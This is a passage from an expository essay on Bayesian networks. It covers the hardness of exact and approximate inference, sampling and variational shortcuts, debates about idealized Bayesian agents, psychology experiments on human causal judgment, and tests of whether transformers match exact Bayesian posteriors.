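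The treewidth of a network is one less than the size of that largest cluster, when the clusters are chosen to make the largest as small as possible. A tree has a treewidth of 1, and the pavement network has a treewidth of 2. Treewidth can be high even when every node has few parents. In a square grid of yes-or-no variables where each depends on the one above it and the one to its left, no node has more than two parents, so a 20-by-20 grid takes at most 1,600 numbers to specify. But its treewidth is at least 20, so some cluster contains at least 21 variables and has a table of more than two million rows. For a 100-by-100 grid, the table has more than 10^30 rows.

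### Logic puzzles in disguise

In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that no algorithm can avoid these enormous tables for every network, unless a large family of famously hard problems turns out to be easy. Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* that the proof relies on the fact that a Bayesian network can encode a logic puzzle.

Suppose a host is deciding which of Ann, Bob and Cat to invite to dinner. At least one of Ann and Bob must come, Bob and Cat won't come together, and Ann won't come without Cat. A network can represent this puzzle with a node for each guest, which is true with probability 0.5, and a node for each rule, which is true exactly when the guest list satisfies that rule. Further nodes combine the rules one at a time, and the last is true only if the list satisfies them all. Two of the eight possible guest lists work (Ann with Cat, and Bob alone),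 so the last node has a 2/8 probability of being true. In general, this probability is the number of solutions divided by the number of possible lists, so it is above zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

With hundreds of guests and rules, the network stays compact, but the number of lists becomes astronomical. Any algorithm that could quickly compute the last node's probability could also quickly determine whether the puzzle has a solution. Computer scientists call a problem NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would provide fast algorithms for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most believe no such algorithm exists. The exact probability also gives the number of solutions, and they believe counting solutions is harder still.

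Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that guaranteeing even a rough answer is NP-hard. An approximation that has to be within, say, 10% of the true probability must be zero when the true probability is zero, so it is enough to tell whether the puzzle has a solution. Allowing a fixed margin of error instead is still hard. Suppose an algorithm could always estimate conditional probabilities to within less than 0.5. The host uses it to estimate how probable it is that Ann comes, given that the list obeys every rule. If the estimate is at least 0.5, the true probability is above zero, so some solution includes Ann and the host puts her on the list. If it is lower, some solution leaves her out, so the host does too. The host then does the same for Bob, given the decision about Ann, and continues through the guests. The finished list is a solution if one exists, and the host can easily check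 whether it obeys every rule. Dagum and Luby extended the result to randomized algorithms that succeed only with high probability, under a slightly stronger assumption.

These results matter for psychology because Bayesian modellers often say that the brain only approximates the inference in their models. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij (2011) reply in the letter *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* that approximating an intractable model is generally intractable too. They don't deny that brains might use sampling or rules of thumb, but they argue that such methods can be both fast and accurate only on restricted inputs, so a modeller who appeals to them should say what the restrictions are.

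### Which restrictions help

Low treewidth makes exact inference fast, as long as each variable has only a few possible values. Kwisthout (2016), in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, notes that theorists know less about what makes approximation tractable. Huggins describes a randomized approximation algorithm, also by Dagum and Luby, that is fast when changing the values of a node's parents can't change the probability of any of the node's own values by too large a factor. The dinner network violates this condition, because breaking a rule takes the probability of its node from 1 to 0. A doctor whose symptoms are all fairly unreliable signs of disease may have an easier problem than a detective whose clues combine by strict logic.

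A restriction of this kind can also generate predictions about people that psychologists can test. In one Bayesian model of how observers infer someone's goals from their actions, finding the most probable combination of goals is hard in general when the person has many goals at once, but easy if one combination is much more probable than the rest. If people use this model, they should struggle to infer many goals at once unless one combination stands out in this way.

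More computing power helps only a little with the hard cases. In the grid, each additional row and column roughly doubles the largest table, so a computer a thousand times as powerful can handle only about ten more rows and columns. Memory is also likely to be a constraint. *Parameterized Completeness Results for Bayesian Inference* (Bodlaender, Donselaar and Kwisthout, 2022) gives evidence, based on a recent conjecture, that exact algorithms need memory that grows exponentially with treewidth. A more capable agent will probably also have a larger and more detailed model of the world, so its inference problem may grow faster than its computing power. For a fixed network of moderate treewidth, however, a faster computer may be enough.

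### Sampling

The simplest shortcut is to run the network forwards as a simulation. In the thermometer example, the doctor could imagine 1,000 patients, drawing each one's infection, fever and reading at random from the tables. About 200 would have a high reading, and about 74 of those would have an infection, which gives the correct credence of 0.37 with a typical error of 0.03. She never has to add up a table of all the combinations, and each patient would take only slightly longer to imagine if the network had more variables.

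This method works poorly when the evidence is rare. If only one patient in a million has the observed combination of symptoms, a million imaginary patients will provide about one useful case. Likelihood weighting avoids discarding the rest by holding the observed variables at their actual values and weighting each imaginary patient by the probability of those observations. But when Murphy and colleagues tried it on ALARM, 200 samples gave credences only weakly correlated with the exact ones, and 1,000 did considerably better. Dagum and Chavez (1993), in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks*, point out that probabilities close to zero make sampling difficult in general, because the number of samples required can grow exponentially with the number of nodes. Even determining whether any finite number would be enough is NP-hard.

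Another family of methods, Markov chain Monte Carlo, starts from one complete state of the network and repeatedly proposes small random changes, such as switching the imaginary patient's infection from present to absent. The rules for accepting changes ensure that, in the long run, the method visits each state in proportion to its posterior probability. This can take a very long time if improbable states separate the probable ones. Some psychologists think people base their judgments on a few samples of this kind, which would explain some of the errors people make.

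### Variational approximation

Variational methods turn inference into a search for the best simple answer. The agent considers only a limited family of distributions, and looks for the member q that is closest to the true posterior. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(q || p), which is the average of log(q / p) when q supplies the weights. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The difficulty is that the agent doesn't know the posterior, so it minimizes a related quantity called the variational free energy. With x for what the agent observes and z for the hidden variables, this is

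F(q) = Σ q(z) log(q(z) / p(x, z)) = KL(q || p(z | x)) − log p(x).

The last term is the same for every q, so the q with the lowest free energy is the closest to the posterior. As Levine explains, the first expression for F can be computed without p(x), which would take a sum over every possible hidden state. It uses only p(x, z), which the agent gets by multiplying entries from the network's tables, and an average over q, which is easy to compute if q is simple.

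Searching only a restricted family of distributions can make an agent overconfident, as the burglar alarm shows. Once the alarm rings, the exact credences are 0.69 for a robbery and 0.34 for a fault, and the two are strongly dependent because at least one must have happened. Suppose the agent considers only distributions that treat them as independent. The free energy is infinite unless the agent gives "neither" zero probability, and an independent distribution can do that only by being certain of a robbery or certain of a fault. If the agent is certain of a robbery, the lowest free energy is log 10, reached by giving a fault a probability of 0.05. If it is certain of a fault, the lowest is log 20, reached by giving a robbery a probability of 0.1. The agent therefore becomes certain of a robbery, when its credence should be 0.69. A larger family of distributions would reduce the error, but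 searching it would take more computation.

### Amortization

An agent that repeatedly faces similar questions can do most of the computation in advance. In amortized inference, a neural network trains on many examples of observations and answers, often from a simulation, until it can compute an approximate posterior directly from a new observation. Coppola's small transformer, which learned to solve inference problems on two-variable graphs, is a simple case. A comment on *How We Picture Bayesian Agents*, an essay by the alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell, gives the game-playing program AlphaZero as another example. Its neural network learns from earlier searches through possible moves, then guides new searches, which supply more training data. The comment places real agents on a spectrum from reflexes to hours of explicit deliberation, depending on how much time they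 have.

Amortization works less well when circumstances change. A doctor who has learned to give infection a credence of 0.37 whenever the thermometer reads high will be right until an epidemic raises the prior probability of infection from 0.1 to 0.3, which makes the correct credence 0.69. A doctor who used message passing would only have to change the prior, but one who relied on the habit would have to relearn it. Amortization also does not escape the hardness results, because a neural network of manageable size that gave good answers for every Bayesian network would be a fast solver for logic puzzles. An amortized network therefore has to specialize in the cases it is likely to be given.

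### Is the ideal Bayesian a reasoner at all?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argues in *Against strong bayesianism* that exact Bayesian inference, the ideal these shortcuts approximate, tells us little about how people or advanced AI systems think. He compares it to Blockhead, Ned Block's imaginary machine that consists only of a gigantic lookup table. Ngo's version contains the best action for every sequence of inputs that could arrive in the next million years, so for that long it would behave exactly like an ideal superintelligence. But studying it would teach us almost nothing about intelligence, since it only looks things up.

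In Ngo's view, the ideal Bayesian has the same defect. To be sure of including the truth among its hypotheses, it must consider every way the universe could be. One standard way to do this is to list all possible computer programs. It must then run each one to get its predictions. A real reasoner does nothing like this, so even though the two would agree given unlimited computation, there is not much reason to expect them to work similarly.

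Ngo supports this with a dialogue in which Alice tries to take the ideal literally. An ideal Bayesian never revisits old evidence, because it drew every consequence when the evidence arrived. Alice wonders whether she should therefore stop thinking about what she already knows, though she hasn't drawn every consequence and so is uncertain about logic as well as the world. People also benefit from making predictions before they see the results, because this protects them from explaining everything after the fact, while an ideal Bayesian gains nothing from it. Bob, who defends Bayesianism, keeps telling Alice to use common sense instead. By the end, his remaining advice is to start from base rates and change one's mind when evidence arrives, which Alice points out other schools of statistics also recommend.

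One reader replied with an analogy to the Carnot engine, an abstract description of the most efficient possible heat engine. The description doesn't by itself improve a car's engine, but engineers learn from it how well any engine could do. Another reader described working on a company's spelling and grammar checker, whose code combined a prior with evidence, though nobody there remembered this. Two exponents that should have been equal had different values. The reader investigated and found that the test data overlapped with the training data, and fixing that improved performance.

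The reply works when one can compute the exact answer or at least recognize a departure from it. Murphy and colleagues could see the credences oscillating on QMR-DT without knowing the right answers, but they needed exact posteriors to discover that averaging the two values usually gave a wrong answer and that damping the messages sometimes made the credences converge to inaccurate values. Millgram makes a related point about rationality. If exact inference requires too much computation, an engineer may be right to build a device that takes shortcuts, but the device's wrong answers are still wrong. Using the ideal as a standard is compatible with most of what Ngo says, since he accepts that one can think of credences as the output of priors and evidence, and score them for accuracy. His objection is stronger against anyone who infers from the standard what happens inside an agent.

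### A Bayesian agent with moving parts

Wentworth and Lorell also reject the idea that an agent loops over every possible world. Their Bayesian agent has a causal model made of small submodels, which it can reuse and connect in different ways, much as a computer program calls the same function many times. They give the example of a model of the factorial function, where the value for n is n times the value for n − 1. The model refers to itself, so a few lines describe an infinite causal graph. Similarly, an agent could use one submodel of how shops work for every shop it visits. Its memory could then be much smaller than the world it represents, if that world has enough repeated structure.

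When the agent observes something, it passes messages outwards from the variables directly affected and stops where they no longer make a difference. Wentworth learns nothing about the price of gasoline from a bird flying past the office window, so the update never reaches that part of the model. Latent variables, such as a "tree" variable that accounts for bark, leaves and roots occurring together, keep the connections sparse.

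Choices are also local. An agent that maximizes expected utility needs to know only the difference in expected utility between its options, not the total for each. When it chooses between a lamb karahi and a burrito for lunch, it can ignore its father's collection of old milk bottles, because they will be equally safe whichever dish it orders.

Finally, the agent caches intermediate results, including how useful various things are for achieving its goals. These stored values can go out of date. An agent might value a coupon because it can exchange it for a coffee, and go on valuing it after learning that the café has closed. It could detect the problem by comparing the coupon's stored value with the value of what the coupon now leads to. This check involves only two neighbouring entries, but sorting out the consequences might take much longer. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that some human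 reflection consists of this process, and that stale caches could explain some inconsistent beliefs and preferences.

This is a good answer to the claim that a Bayesian agent would have to simulate every possible universe. The agent they describe has finite memory, ignores most of the world most of the time, and processes information in a way that Blockhead doesn't. But they say that the right message-passing algorithm for large models is an open problem, and the hardness results suggest that no algorithm will work for all of them. In the dinner puzzle, every link is local, yet one guest's refusal can change what is possible for everyone else. The lunch example works because lunch has few consequences. An agent deciding whether to start a war could leave out far fewer parts of its model.

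It can also be very hard to infer a short program's inputs from its output. A model in which someone picks two large primes and multiplies them takes a line or two to write, but an agent that sees only the product must factor it to infer the primes, and the RSA cipher relies on this being difficult. Reusable submodels therefore reduce the storage needed for beliefs much more reliably than the computation needed to update them.

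The caches make the account harder to test. One commenter asked whether it might be "cache all the way down", and a reply explained that the agent computes most cached values from other cached values. If so, the agent may be doing very little Bayesian inference at any moment, and almost any inconsistency could come from a stale entry. To rule anything out, Wentworth and Lorell would have to say which results the agent stores and how often it checks them. If their account is right, though, an agent's mistakes should often be answers that were correct given its earlier beliefs, like the value of the coupon before the café closed. Inconsistencies that don't fit any of its earlier beliefs would need a different explanation.

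## How well Bayesian networks describe human judgment

Psychologists usually test whether people reason with Bayesian networks by giving them very small ones. Three or four yes-or-no variables have at most 16 combinations of values, so exact inference takes only a few additions, and the enormous tables that some large networks require can't explain wrong answers. According to *Emergent representations of graphical structure in mechanistic neural models of causal judgment* (2026), such graphs are the most widely used formal description of causal knowledge. People use them well for some purposes but repeatedly make the same few errors.

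### Blickets and puppets

A "blicket detector" is a box that seems to light up and play music when certain blocks, called blickets, are put on top of it, though a hidden assistant controls it. *A theory of causal learning in children* (Gopnik, Glymour and colleagues, 2004) describes an experiment in which three- and four-year-olds saw block A make the machine play and block B fail to. The experimenter then put both blocks on together twice, and the machine played each time. The children said that A was a blicket 96% of the time, but said the same of B only 41% of the time. In a comparison task, B was put on alone three times and the machine played on the last two, and the children called B a blicket 81.5% of the time. The machine played on two of B's three turns in both tasks, so the children can't have judged B only by how often the machine played. They were less likely to call B a blicket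 when A could explain the music.

The children could also act on what they had learned. In another version, the machine was playing with both blocks on it when the experimenter asked them to make it stop. They had never seen anyone do this, but 75% of the time they removed only block A.

Another experiment tested whether children would change their minds about a block that was off the machine. Blocks A and B together made the machine play twice, and then the experimenter tried A alone. The children always said that B was a blicket if A failed, but only 31% of the time if A worked. The Rescorla–Wagner rule, a standard model of learning by association, adjusts estimates only for things present on a given trial. It therefore predicts the same judgment about B in both conditions, although modified versions of the rule avoid this mistake.

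Suppose a Bayesian starts with a credence of 1/2 that each block is a blicket. When the two blocks together make the machine play, the credence for B rises to 2/3. It then rises to 1 if A fails alone, or falls back to 1/2 if A works alone, which is called explaining away. The children's answers fit this pattern but don't quite establish it. Yes-or-no answers show only roughly how confident a child is, and a child whose credence in B stayed at 2/3 after A worked alone would also answer differently in the two conditions.

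Children can also work out the direction of an arrow. Sixteen four-year-olds learned that a "special" puppet always makes the other one move, then watched two puppets move at the same time. Next, the experimenter visibly pulled one puppet, Y, up and down by its stick, while the other, X, stayed still. The children picked X as the special puppet 78% of the time. Pulling Y from outside leaves any arrow from Y to X in place, so X should have moved if Y were special. A control group saw the experimenter put a rock in front of Y instead, and chose X only 31% of the time.

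A child could also reach this answer by elimination, since Y had failed to move X and the question allowed for only one special puppet. Gopnik and colleagues therefore ran a version with separate questions about each puppet, and they consider their overall results consistent with Bayesian networks. The children saw only a handful of trials, too few to estimate a probability, so they must have assumed that what they saw was typical or brought firm expectations about how machines work. The experiments are therefore better evidence about how children infer what causes what than about whether they hold precise credences.

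### Seeing and doing

Adults can also distinguish between observing a variable and setting it. In *Seeing Versus Doing*, Waldmann and Hagmayer (2005) showed 48 university students the levels of three invented substances in the blood of 20 chimpanzees. Half of the students read that pixin causes both sonin and xanthan. The others read that sonin causes pixin, which causes xanthan. Both groups saw the same 20 animals, and in 16 of them the three levels were either all high or all normal.

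The students then estimated how many of 20 new animals would have high xanthan. In some questions a doctor had found the animals' sonin to be high or normal, and in others the doctor had raised or lowered it with an injection. If pixin is the common cause, changing sonin by injection has no effect on xanthan, so about half of the animals should have high xanthan whether the doctor raises or lowers their sonin.

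| What happened to sonin | Common cause: network | Common cause: students | Chain: network | Chain: students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor finds it high | 16 | 14.8 | 16 | 13.7 |
| Doctor finds it normal | 4 | 3.3 | 4 | 3.1 |
| Doctor raises it | 10 | 9.0 | 16 | 14.0 |
| Doctor lowers it | 10 | 6.3 | 4 | 3.1 |

The network's answers follow from the graph and the data on the 20 animals, so the modellers had nothing to adjust. Both groups had the same data and neither had seen an injection before, so their different answers about the injections must come from the different graphs. An earlier experiment with 50 students and five substances gave similar results, and later experiments found that students' predictions also depended on how common the cause was and how strong its effects were.

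The fit is worse for lowering sonin in the common-cause graph, where the students' average was 6.3 instead of 10. Waldmann and Hagmayer suggest that the students were unsure what it would mean to lower a level that was already normal. Individual answers also varied widely. For raising sonin in the same graph, the standard deviation was almost 6 on a scale from 0 to 20, so an average of 9.0 doesn't mean that a typical student answered close to 10. Some may have ignored the distinction while others overcorrected.

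### Markov violations and weak explaining away

People do worse at following the Markov condition, which implies that once they know a cause is present, learning about one of its effects should not change their estimate of another. In an early demonstration, *Feature Inference and the Causal Structure of Categories* (2005), Bob Rehder and Russell Burnett taught people about invented categories whose features caused one another, then asked them to infer a missing feature. Participants judged the missing feature more probable when more of the category's other typical features were present, including features that the graph made irrelevant.

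The size of this error varies. In two studies that Benjamin Rottman and Reid Hastie published in 2016, people rated an effect 19 and 13 percentage points more probable when the other effect was present than when it was absent. Other experimenters have found smaller differences, and sometimes none. In *Do Markov Violations and Failures of Explaining Away Persist with Experience?*, Rottman and Hastie (2015) considered whether people make the error because of how they learn about the network. Kolvoort, Fisher and colleagues (2024), summarizing the literature in *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure*, report that people violate the Markov condition however they learn about the network.

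Kolvoort and colleagues also measured explaining away. Their participants learned that two things, such as low interest rates and high trade deficits, each cause a third, such as low retirement savings. This graph has three nodes and two arrows, like the one for the burglar alarm. Participants then looked at 32 example economies, with each cause present in half of them. Savings were never low without a cause, and they were low half of the time with one cause and three-quarters of the time with both. Participants then judged the probability that interest rates were low, given various facts.

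| Known facts | Network's answer | Correct change from first row | Participants' average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings are low | 71.4% | | |
| Savings are low, trade deficit is normal | 100% | +28.6 points | +0.5 points |
| Savings are low, trade deficit is high | 60% | −11.4 points | +4.9 points |

In the second row, one of the two possible causes is absent, so the other must be present. The children with the blicket detector easily made a very similar inference, but the adults barely changed their answers. In the third row, their answers shifted in the wrong direction, though the change could be due to chance.

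These were also the participants who did best. Kolvoort and colleagues excluded 15 of 41 students whose answers were off by more than 18 points on average, the error someone would make by answering 50% to every question. In an online repetition they excluded 20 of 37 people. They chose the cutoff in advance, and the excluded people seem not to have understood or followed the instructions. But excluding the people whose answers were furthest from the network's probably makes the network look like a better description of human judgment than it is.

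The third common error is conservatism, or giving answers too close to 50%. Rottman and Hastie concluded in a 2014 review that many judgments fall between 50% and the network's answer. In the first experiment by Kolvoort and colleagues, answers were on average about 5 points too close to 50%.

### Hidden causes, associations and small samples

One explanation for Markov violations is that people reason correctly with a different graph from the experimenter's. Suppose an infection can cause a fever and a cough, half of infections are severe, and each symptom has a probability of 0.9 in severe cases and 0.6 in mild ones. A doctor who knows only that a patient is infected should have a credence of 0.75 that the patient has a fever. If she learns that the patient has a cough, her credence should rise to 0.78, because the infection is more likely to be severe. If she learns that there is no cough,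 it should fall to 0.66. An experimenter who had left severity out of the graph would record this 12-point difference as a Markov violation, even though the doctor had made no mistake.

Rehder and Burnett proposed a shared hidden cause of this kind. Park and Sloman (2013) found violations of about 20 points in some judgments and almost none in others, and argued that people's beliefs about the mechanisms explain the difference. People use one effect to predict another when they think the same mechanism produces both.

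Hidden causes could also weaken explaining away. If participants assumed that something unmentioned produces low savings 30% of the time, the correct changes in the table would shrink from +28.6 and −11.4 points to about +8 and −5. That would account for much of the error, but not for a change in the wrong direction. Hidden causes or links are also sometimes implausible. *Discounting and Augmentation in Causal Conditional Reasoning* considers a link between rain and a garden sprinkler, which makes sense because people leave sprinklers off when it rains. A car breaking down and its driver sleeping in would each make the driver late for work, but there is no similar reason to expect a link between them.

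On an associative account, people ignore the direction of the arrows and treat related things as going together. A simple way to do this is to count the known facts that favour the conclusion. Someone who does this will think an effect more probable when the other effect is present. In the retirement example, they will also treat a high trade deficit as a sign of low interest rates, when it should be slight evidence against low rates.

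Davis and Rehder proposed in 2020 that people use the right network but take too few samples from it. Their mutation sampler, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, starts from a state that fits all the causal links at a glance, such as every variable present or every variable absent. It proposes switching one variable at a time, accepting every switch to a more probable state and only some to less probable ones. The probability judgment is a proportion of the states it has visited. Over thousands of steps the starting point wouldn't matter, but after a dozen the sampler has spent too much time near it.

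For example, suppose a cause is present half of the time, and each of its two effects has a probability of 0.75 with the cause and 0.25 without it. Pooling many of the sampler's runs, each twelve states long, gives a probability for one effect, given the cause, of 79% when the other effect is present and 75% when it is absent. The correct answer is 75% in both cases. A single run may also miss the relevant states, in which case the model's estimate is 50%. This lowers the second figure more than the first, because the sampler less often visits states where the cause is present and the other effect is absent.

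The Bayesian sampler of Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020) explains conservatism more directly. People draw N samples, count the number S that have the feature in question, and then adjust for having seen so few. Their estimate is

(S + β) / (N + 2β),

where β measures how strongly they expect moderate probabilities. If N is 10 and β is 1, someone who finds the feature in nine samples out of ten answers 83%. This adjustment is reasonable for a small sample, but it produces incoherent credences. Suppose six out of ten remembered days were rainy, three of them with wind and three without. The estimate for rain is 7/12, or 58%, while the estimates for rain with wind and rain without wind are 33% each and add up to 67%.

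### Tests that tell the explanations apart

A promising test of the mutation sampler is to find graphs in which it predicts different errors. In *A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning*, Rehder (2025) used a graph in which one variable causes two others, which both cause a fourth. If every cause makes its effect more likely, the sampler starts with all four variables present or all four absent, which should produce the usual Markov violation between the two middle variables. Rehder then changed one link so that one of the middle variables prevented the fourth instead of causing it. The first variable then makes the fourth more likely by one route and less likely by the other, and no state fits all four links. The sampler therefore has no preferred starting point, so the violation should disappear.

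Rehder tested this on 112 undergraduates at New York University. With the original links, the students rated one middle variable 9.6 points more probable when the other was present than when it was absent. With either lower link changed, the difference was 2.5 points, which was not statistically significant. The sampler can also explain an unusual result from an earlier experiment. When a common cause promoted one effect and prevented the other, the Markov violation reversed, so that people judged one effect less probable when the other was present.

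The hidden-cause explanation doesn't easily account for the 2025 result. If people imagine something that makes both middle variables more likely, changing a link further down the graph gives them no obvious reason to stop imagining it. But an associative account that allows negative links might explain the result as well as the sampler does. In the changed graph, the two middle variables support each other through the first variable and oppose each other through the last one, so these influences could roughly cancel out. Rehder compared the sampler only with exact inference, so the experiment doesn't settle which of these explanations is right. The differences in fit were also small. In the two changed graphs, exact inference fitted slightly better than the sampler once the comparison allowed for the sampler's extra parameter.

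Time pressure is a more direct test, since people in a hurry should take fewer samples and make larger errors. Kolvoort and colleagues gave participants 6, 9 or 20 seconds per question. The average error rose from 12.6 points with the longest deadline to 14.5 with the shortest, but Markov violations and failures to explain away stayed the same. For Markov violations in chains and common-cause graphs, the data from the first experiment favoured no effect of the deadline over some effect by more than 100 to 1.

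Conservatism behaved differently, increasing as people approached a short deadline and being strongest when they had little confidence in their answers. Kolvoort and colleagues conclude that it has a different source from the other two errors. They suggest that people combine what they work out with a prior expectation of what a sensible answer looks like, which resembles the Bayesian sampler's adjustment.

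The mutation sampler could still fit these results if people stop after about the same number of samples however much time they have. Rehder estimated that people take about 17 steps, and six seconds may be enough for those. But the model would then need an account of when people stop, and without one it loses its most natural prediction about time. Associative habits fit these results more easily, because people may count favourable facts so quickly that a deadline doesn't interfere.

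Other evidence favours sampling. Exact inference gives the same answer every time, but people often answer the same question differently when asked again. *Models of Variability in Probabilistic Causal Judgments* examines this with a common cause and two effects, using several versions of each question. Rehder reports that the mutation sampler explained the variation better than unsteady responses or misread questions did. Plausibly, then, people sample and also have associative habits, but the experiments so far don't show how much each contributes.

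### Models fitted after the fact

With this many ways to explain an error, a Bayesian modeller may be able to fit almost anything. Jones and Love made this complaint in their 2011 critique of Bayesian psychology. They argued that Bayes' rule does little more than tally the evidence for competing hypotheses, like counting votes. The interesting predictions come from the hypotheses and priors, which the modeller chooses and can adjust until the model matches the data.

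In *How Robust Are Probabilistic Models of Higher-Level Cognition?*, Marcus and Davis (2013) extended the complaint to the choice of tasks. Modellers could report successes in tasks where people do well and leave out similar tasks where people do badly. They also pointed out that models differ in how they turn credences into choices. Suppose a model gives one option a credence of 0.7. If people always choose the most probable option, the model predicts that everyone will choose it, but if people choose in proportion to their credences, it predicts that only 70% will. A researcher who can pick either rule after seeing the results has a much better chance of a good fit.

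Goodman and colleagues replied in *Relevant and Robust* (2015) that they had never claimed the mind was optimal at everything. In their view, a Bayesian model is a hypothesis about what people know and assume in some domain, and researchers should judge it by how well it predicts behaviour across many experiments. They also defended their rule for turning credences into choices as standard in psychology.

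This reply is fair for experiments like the one with the chimpanzees, where the graph and the data determined the predictions, and for Rehder's experiment, which tested a prediction derived from an existing model. The time-pressure experiments show that a sampling model can get a prediction wrong. The complaint is stronger against fitted curves. For the comparisons, Rehder fitted four or five parameters to each student's 32 answers, and a good fit of this kind is less impressive than finding that an error disappeared in the condition where the model predicted it would.

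The objection that such explanations can't be tested is strongest against hidden causes. Any coherent credences fit some Bayesian network, so if a researcher may add a hidden cause whenever people violate the Markov condition, no violation can count against networks in general. To make the explanation testable, the researcher has to say beforehand what the hidden cause is and when people should stop believing in it. Park and Sloman's work on mechanisms comes closer to this, because an experimenter can change what people believe about a mechanism and see whether the violation disappears.

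### Which claims hold, and for which tasks

The as-if claim, that the network predicts people's answers, is most accurate for questions about structure. People can usually tell which of two things causes the other, which block to remove, and whether an injection will affect something further along. A causal Bayesian network predicts the pattern of these answers well, at least for groups. It predicts numerical probabilities less well, and in the retirement experiment it failed badly on explaining away. After learning of a second cause, people are likely to revise the probability of the first by less than the network predicts, or in the wrong direction.

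The claim that people approximate inference over a network is reasonable for small causal systems, if it allows for errors of 10 or even 20 points. The sampling models make the claim more precise by predicting which errors people will make. But if the Markov violations come mainly from counting associations, the claim would be false for those judgments, even where people's answers were close to the network's.

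These experiments provide almost no support for the literal claim. Gopnik and colleagues say they are not proposing that children have "little graphs in their heads", and they place their theory at Marr's computational level, which does not specify the procedure the mind uses. The experiments with adults are even less informative about how people store beliefs, because the experimenters supplied the graph. Waldmann and Hagmayer's students could look back at a diagram while they answered, and Rehder kept a description of the causal links on the screen.

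A fixed graph may also capture some everyday causal knowledge poorly. Sloman and Lagnado (2015), in *Causality in Thought*, consider causal Bayesian networks the best standard for causal reasoning but an incomplete account of how people think. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, note that someone who knows how cups behave readily applies this to bowls, an analogy that is awkward to express in a causal graph. They argue that people manage with incomplete models that they build for the situation at hand and discard or revise when their goals change. This resembles Pearl's later suggestion that people assemble small networks from stored fragments. The experiments show that people can reason fairly well with a fragment of three or four variables, but don't test whether a person's fragments would fit together into one consistent network.

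## How well Bayesian networks describe neural networks and language models

A neural network learns to predict text by adjusting its weights, and nobody gives it a graph or a table of credences. Anyone who attributes credences to it therefore has to say where they are. They might be in the probabilities it outputs, in internal states that those probabilities depend on, or in its answers to questions about causes and evidence. A network could look Bayesian by one of these standards and not by another.

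Training gives a general reason to expect Bayesian outputs from a network that predicts the next symbol. The network's loss on each symbol is −log q, where q is the probability it gave to the symbol that came next. Its average loss is lowest when its probabilities match the true frequencies in every context. Suppose half of the training sequences come from a coin that lands heads 80% of the time, and half from a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. After one head, a Bayesian has a credence of 0.8 in the first coin and gives another head a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Of the training sequences that begin with a head, 68% continue with another, so a perfectly trained network gives the same answer. But the network could have learned that figure without representing the two coins.

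### Matching a known posterior

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, tested how closely small networks match exact Bayesian inference. They used tasks they call Bayesian wind tunnels, in which researchers can calculate the exact posterior and there are far too many possible cases to memorize. In one task, a secret code turns each of 20 symbols into a different symbol, which allows about 2.4 × 10^18 codes. The network sees examples one at a time and predicts what each new symbol turns into. The correct prediction spreads probability evenly over the outputs that haven't appeared yet, so its entropy, a measure of uncertainty, falls from 4.3 bits at the start to 1 bit when two outputs are left. On 2,000 new codes, the entropy of a transformer's predictions was within 0.003 bits of the correct value on average.

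Another task used hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states (five in this case) and produce a symbol at each step. Every sequence began with a description of a new process. Over 20 steps, the length used in training, the transformer's average error was below 0.0001 bits. It rose to 0.0125 bits over 30 steps and 0.029 bits over 50, with no sudden jump after step 20. This suggests that the transformer had learned an update it could repeat rather than a separate answer for each position.

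Agarwal and colleagues also compared different kinds of networks of roughly similar size. This time, they did not optimize the transformer for each task. A third task tested whether a network could look up an earlier item when given a cue.

| Network | Secret code (error in bits) | Hidden states (error in bits) | Lookup (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba, a recent recurrent network | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
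| LSTM, an older recurrent network | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| Plain feed-forward network | 1.85 | 0.40 | chance |

The plain network received the whole sequence at once but had no mechanism for comparing positions. The LSTM's mixed results are more informative. It did well on the secret code because it only had to track which outputs had appeared. Any network that does this and divides the probability evenly among the remaining outputs will match the exact posterior over 2.4 × 10^18 codes without representing any individual code. The hidden-state task is better evidence of Bayesian updating because no such simple rule gives the right answer.

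### Choosing between kinds of hypothesis

In these tasks, the kind of hypothesis was always known in advance. Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026), in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, required the network to infer this too. Half of their codes for the numbers 0 to 15 were rotations, which add a fixed number and wrap around after 15. The other half could be any one-to-one code. If the first example is 3 → 8, the only possible rotation adds 5. That rotation always maps 10 to 15, whereas an arbitrary code that maps 3 to 8 does so with probability 1/15. Seeing 10 → 15 should therefore raise the probability of a rotation from 1/2 to 15/16, and a third matching example should raise it to 210/211.

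A transformer with 2.8 million parameters learned to do this with an average error of 0.12 bits. It failed when the researchers replaced the numbers with labels that changed from one sequence to the next, with an error of 1.28 bits, even though each sequence began with a key to its labels. A model with 316 million parameters still had an error of 1.17 bits. An exact Bayesian would do equally well on both versions, because the key supplies the missing information. A model trained only to read the key did so perfectly, but one that had to read the key and then add was right only 18.6% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing.

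Changing the labels did not hurt a transformer's performance when the pattern required no arithmetic. It could recognize codes in which b turns into a whenever a turns into b to within about 0.01 bits, whatever the labels. But it failed on rules of the form "multiply by m and add k" even with ordinary numbers. Its error was 1.11 bits, and a model nine times as large did no better.

The transformers seem to have learned procedures for particular families of problems rather than a general method of applying Bayes' rule. Any amortized network has to specialize, but a short program can easily check for a rule like "multiply by a and add b". The limitation here therefore came from which procedures training found, and Dalal and colleagues leave open whether a different training method would find more.

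They also tested five commercial language models, all since superseded, on the "a to b, b to a" task. The models' uncertainty fell as evidence accumulated, as it should. GPT-4o came closest overall to the correct posterior over the two kinds of code, but its error was still 0.60 bits, about 55 times that of the small transformer trained for the task. The comparison is rough because the researchers had to estimate the language models' probabilities from the five most likely continuations or from 20 samples.

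### The martingale test

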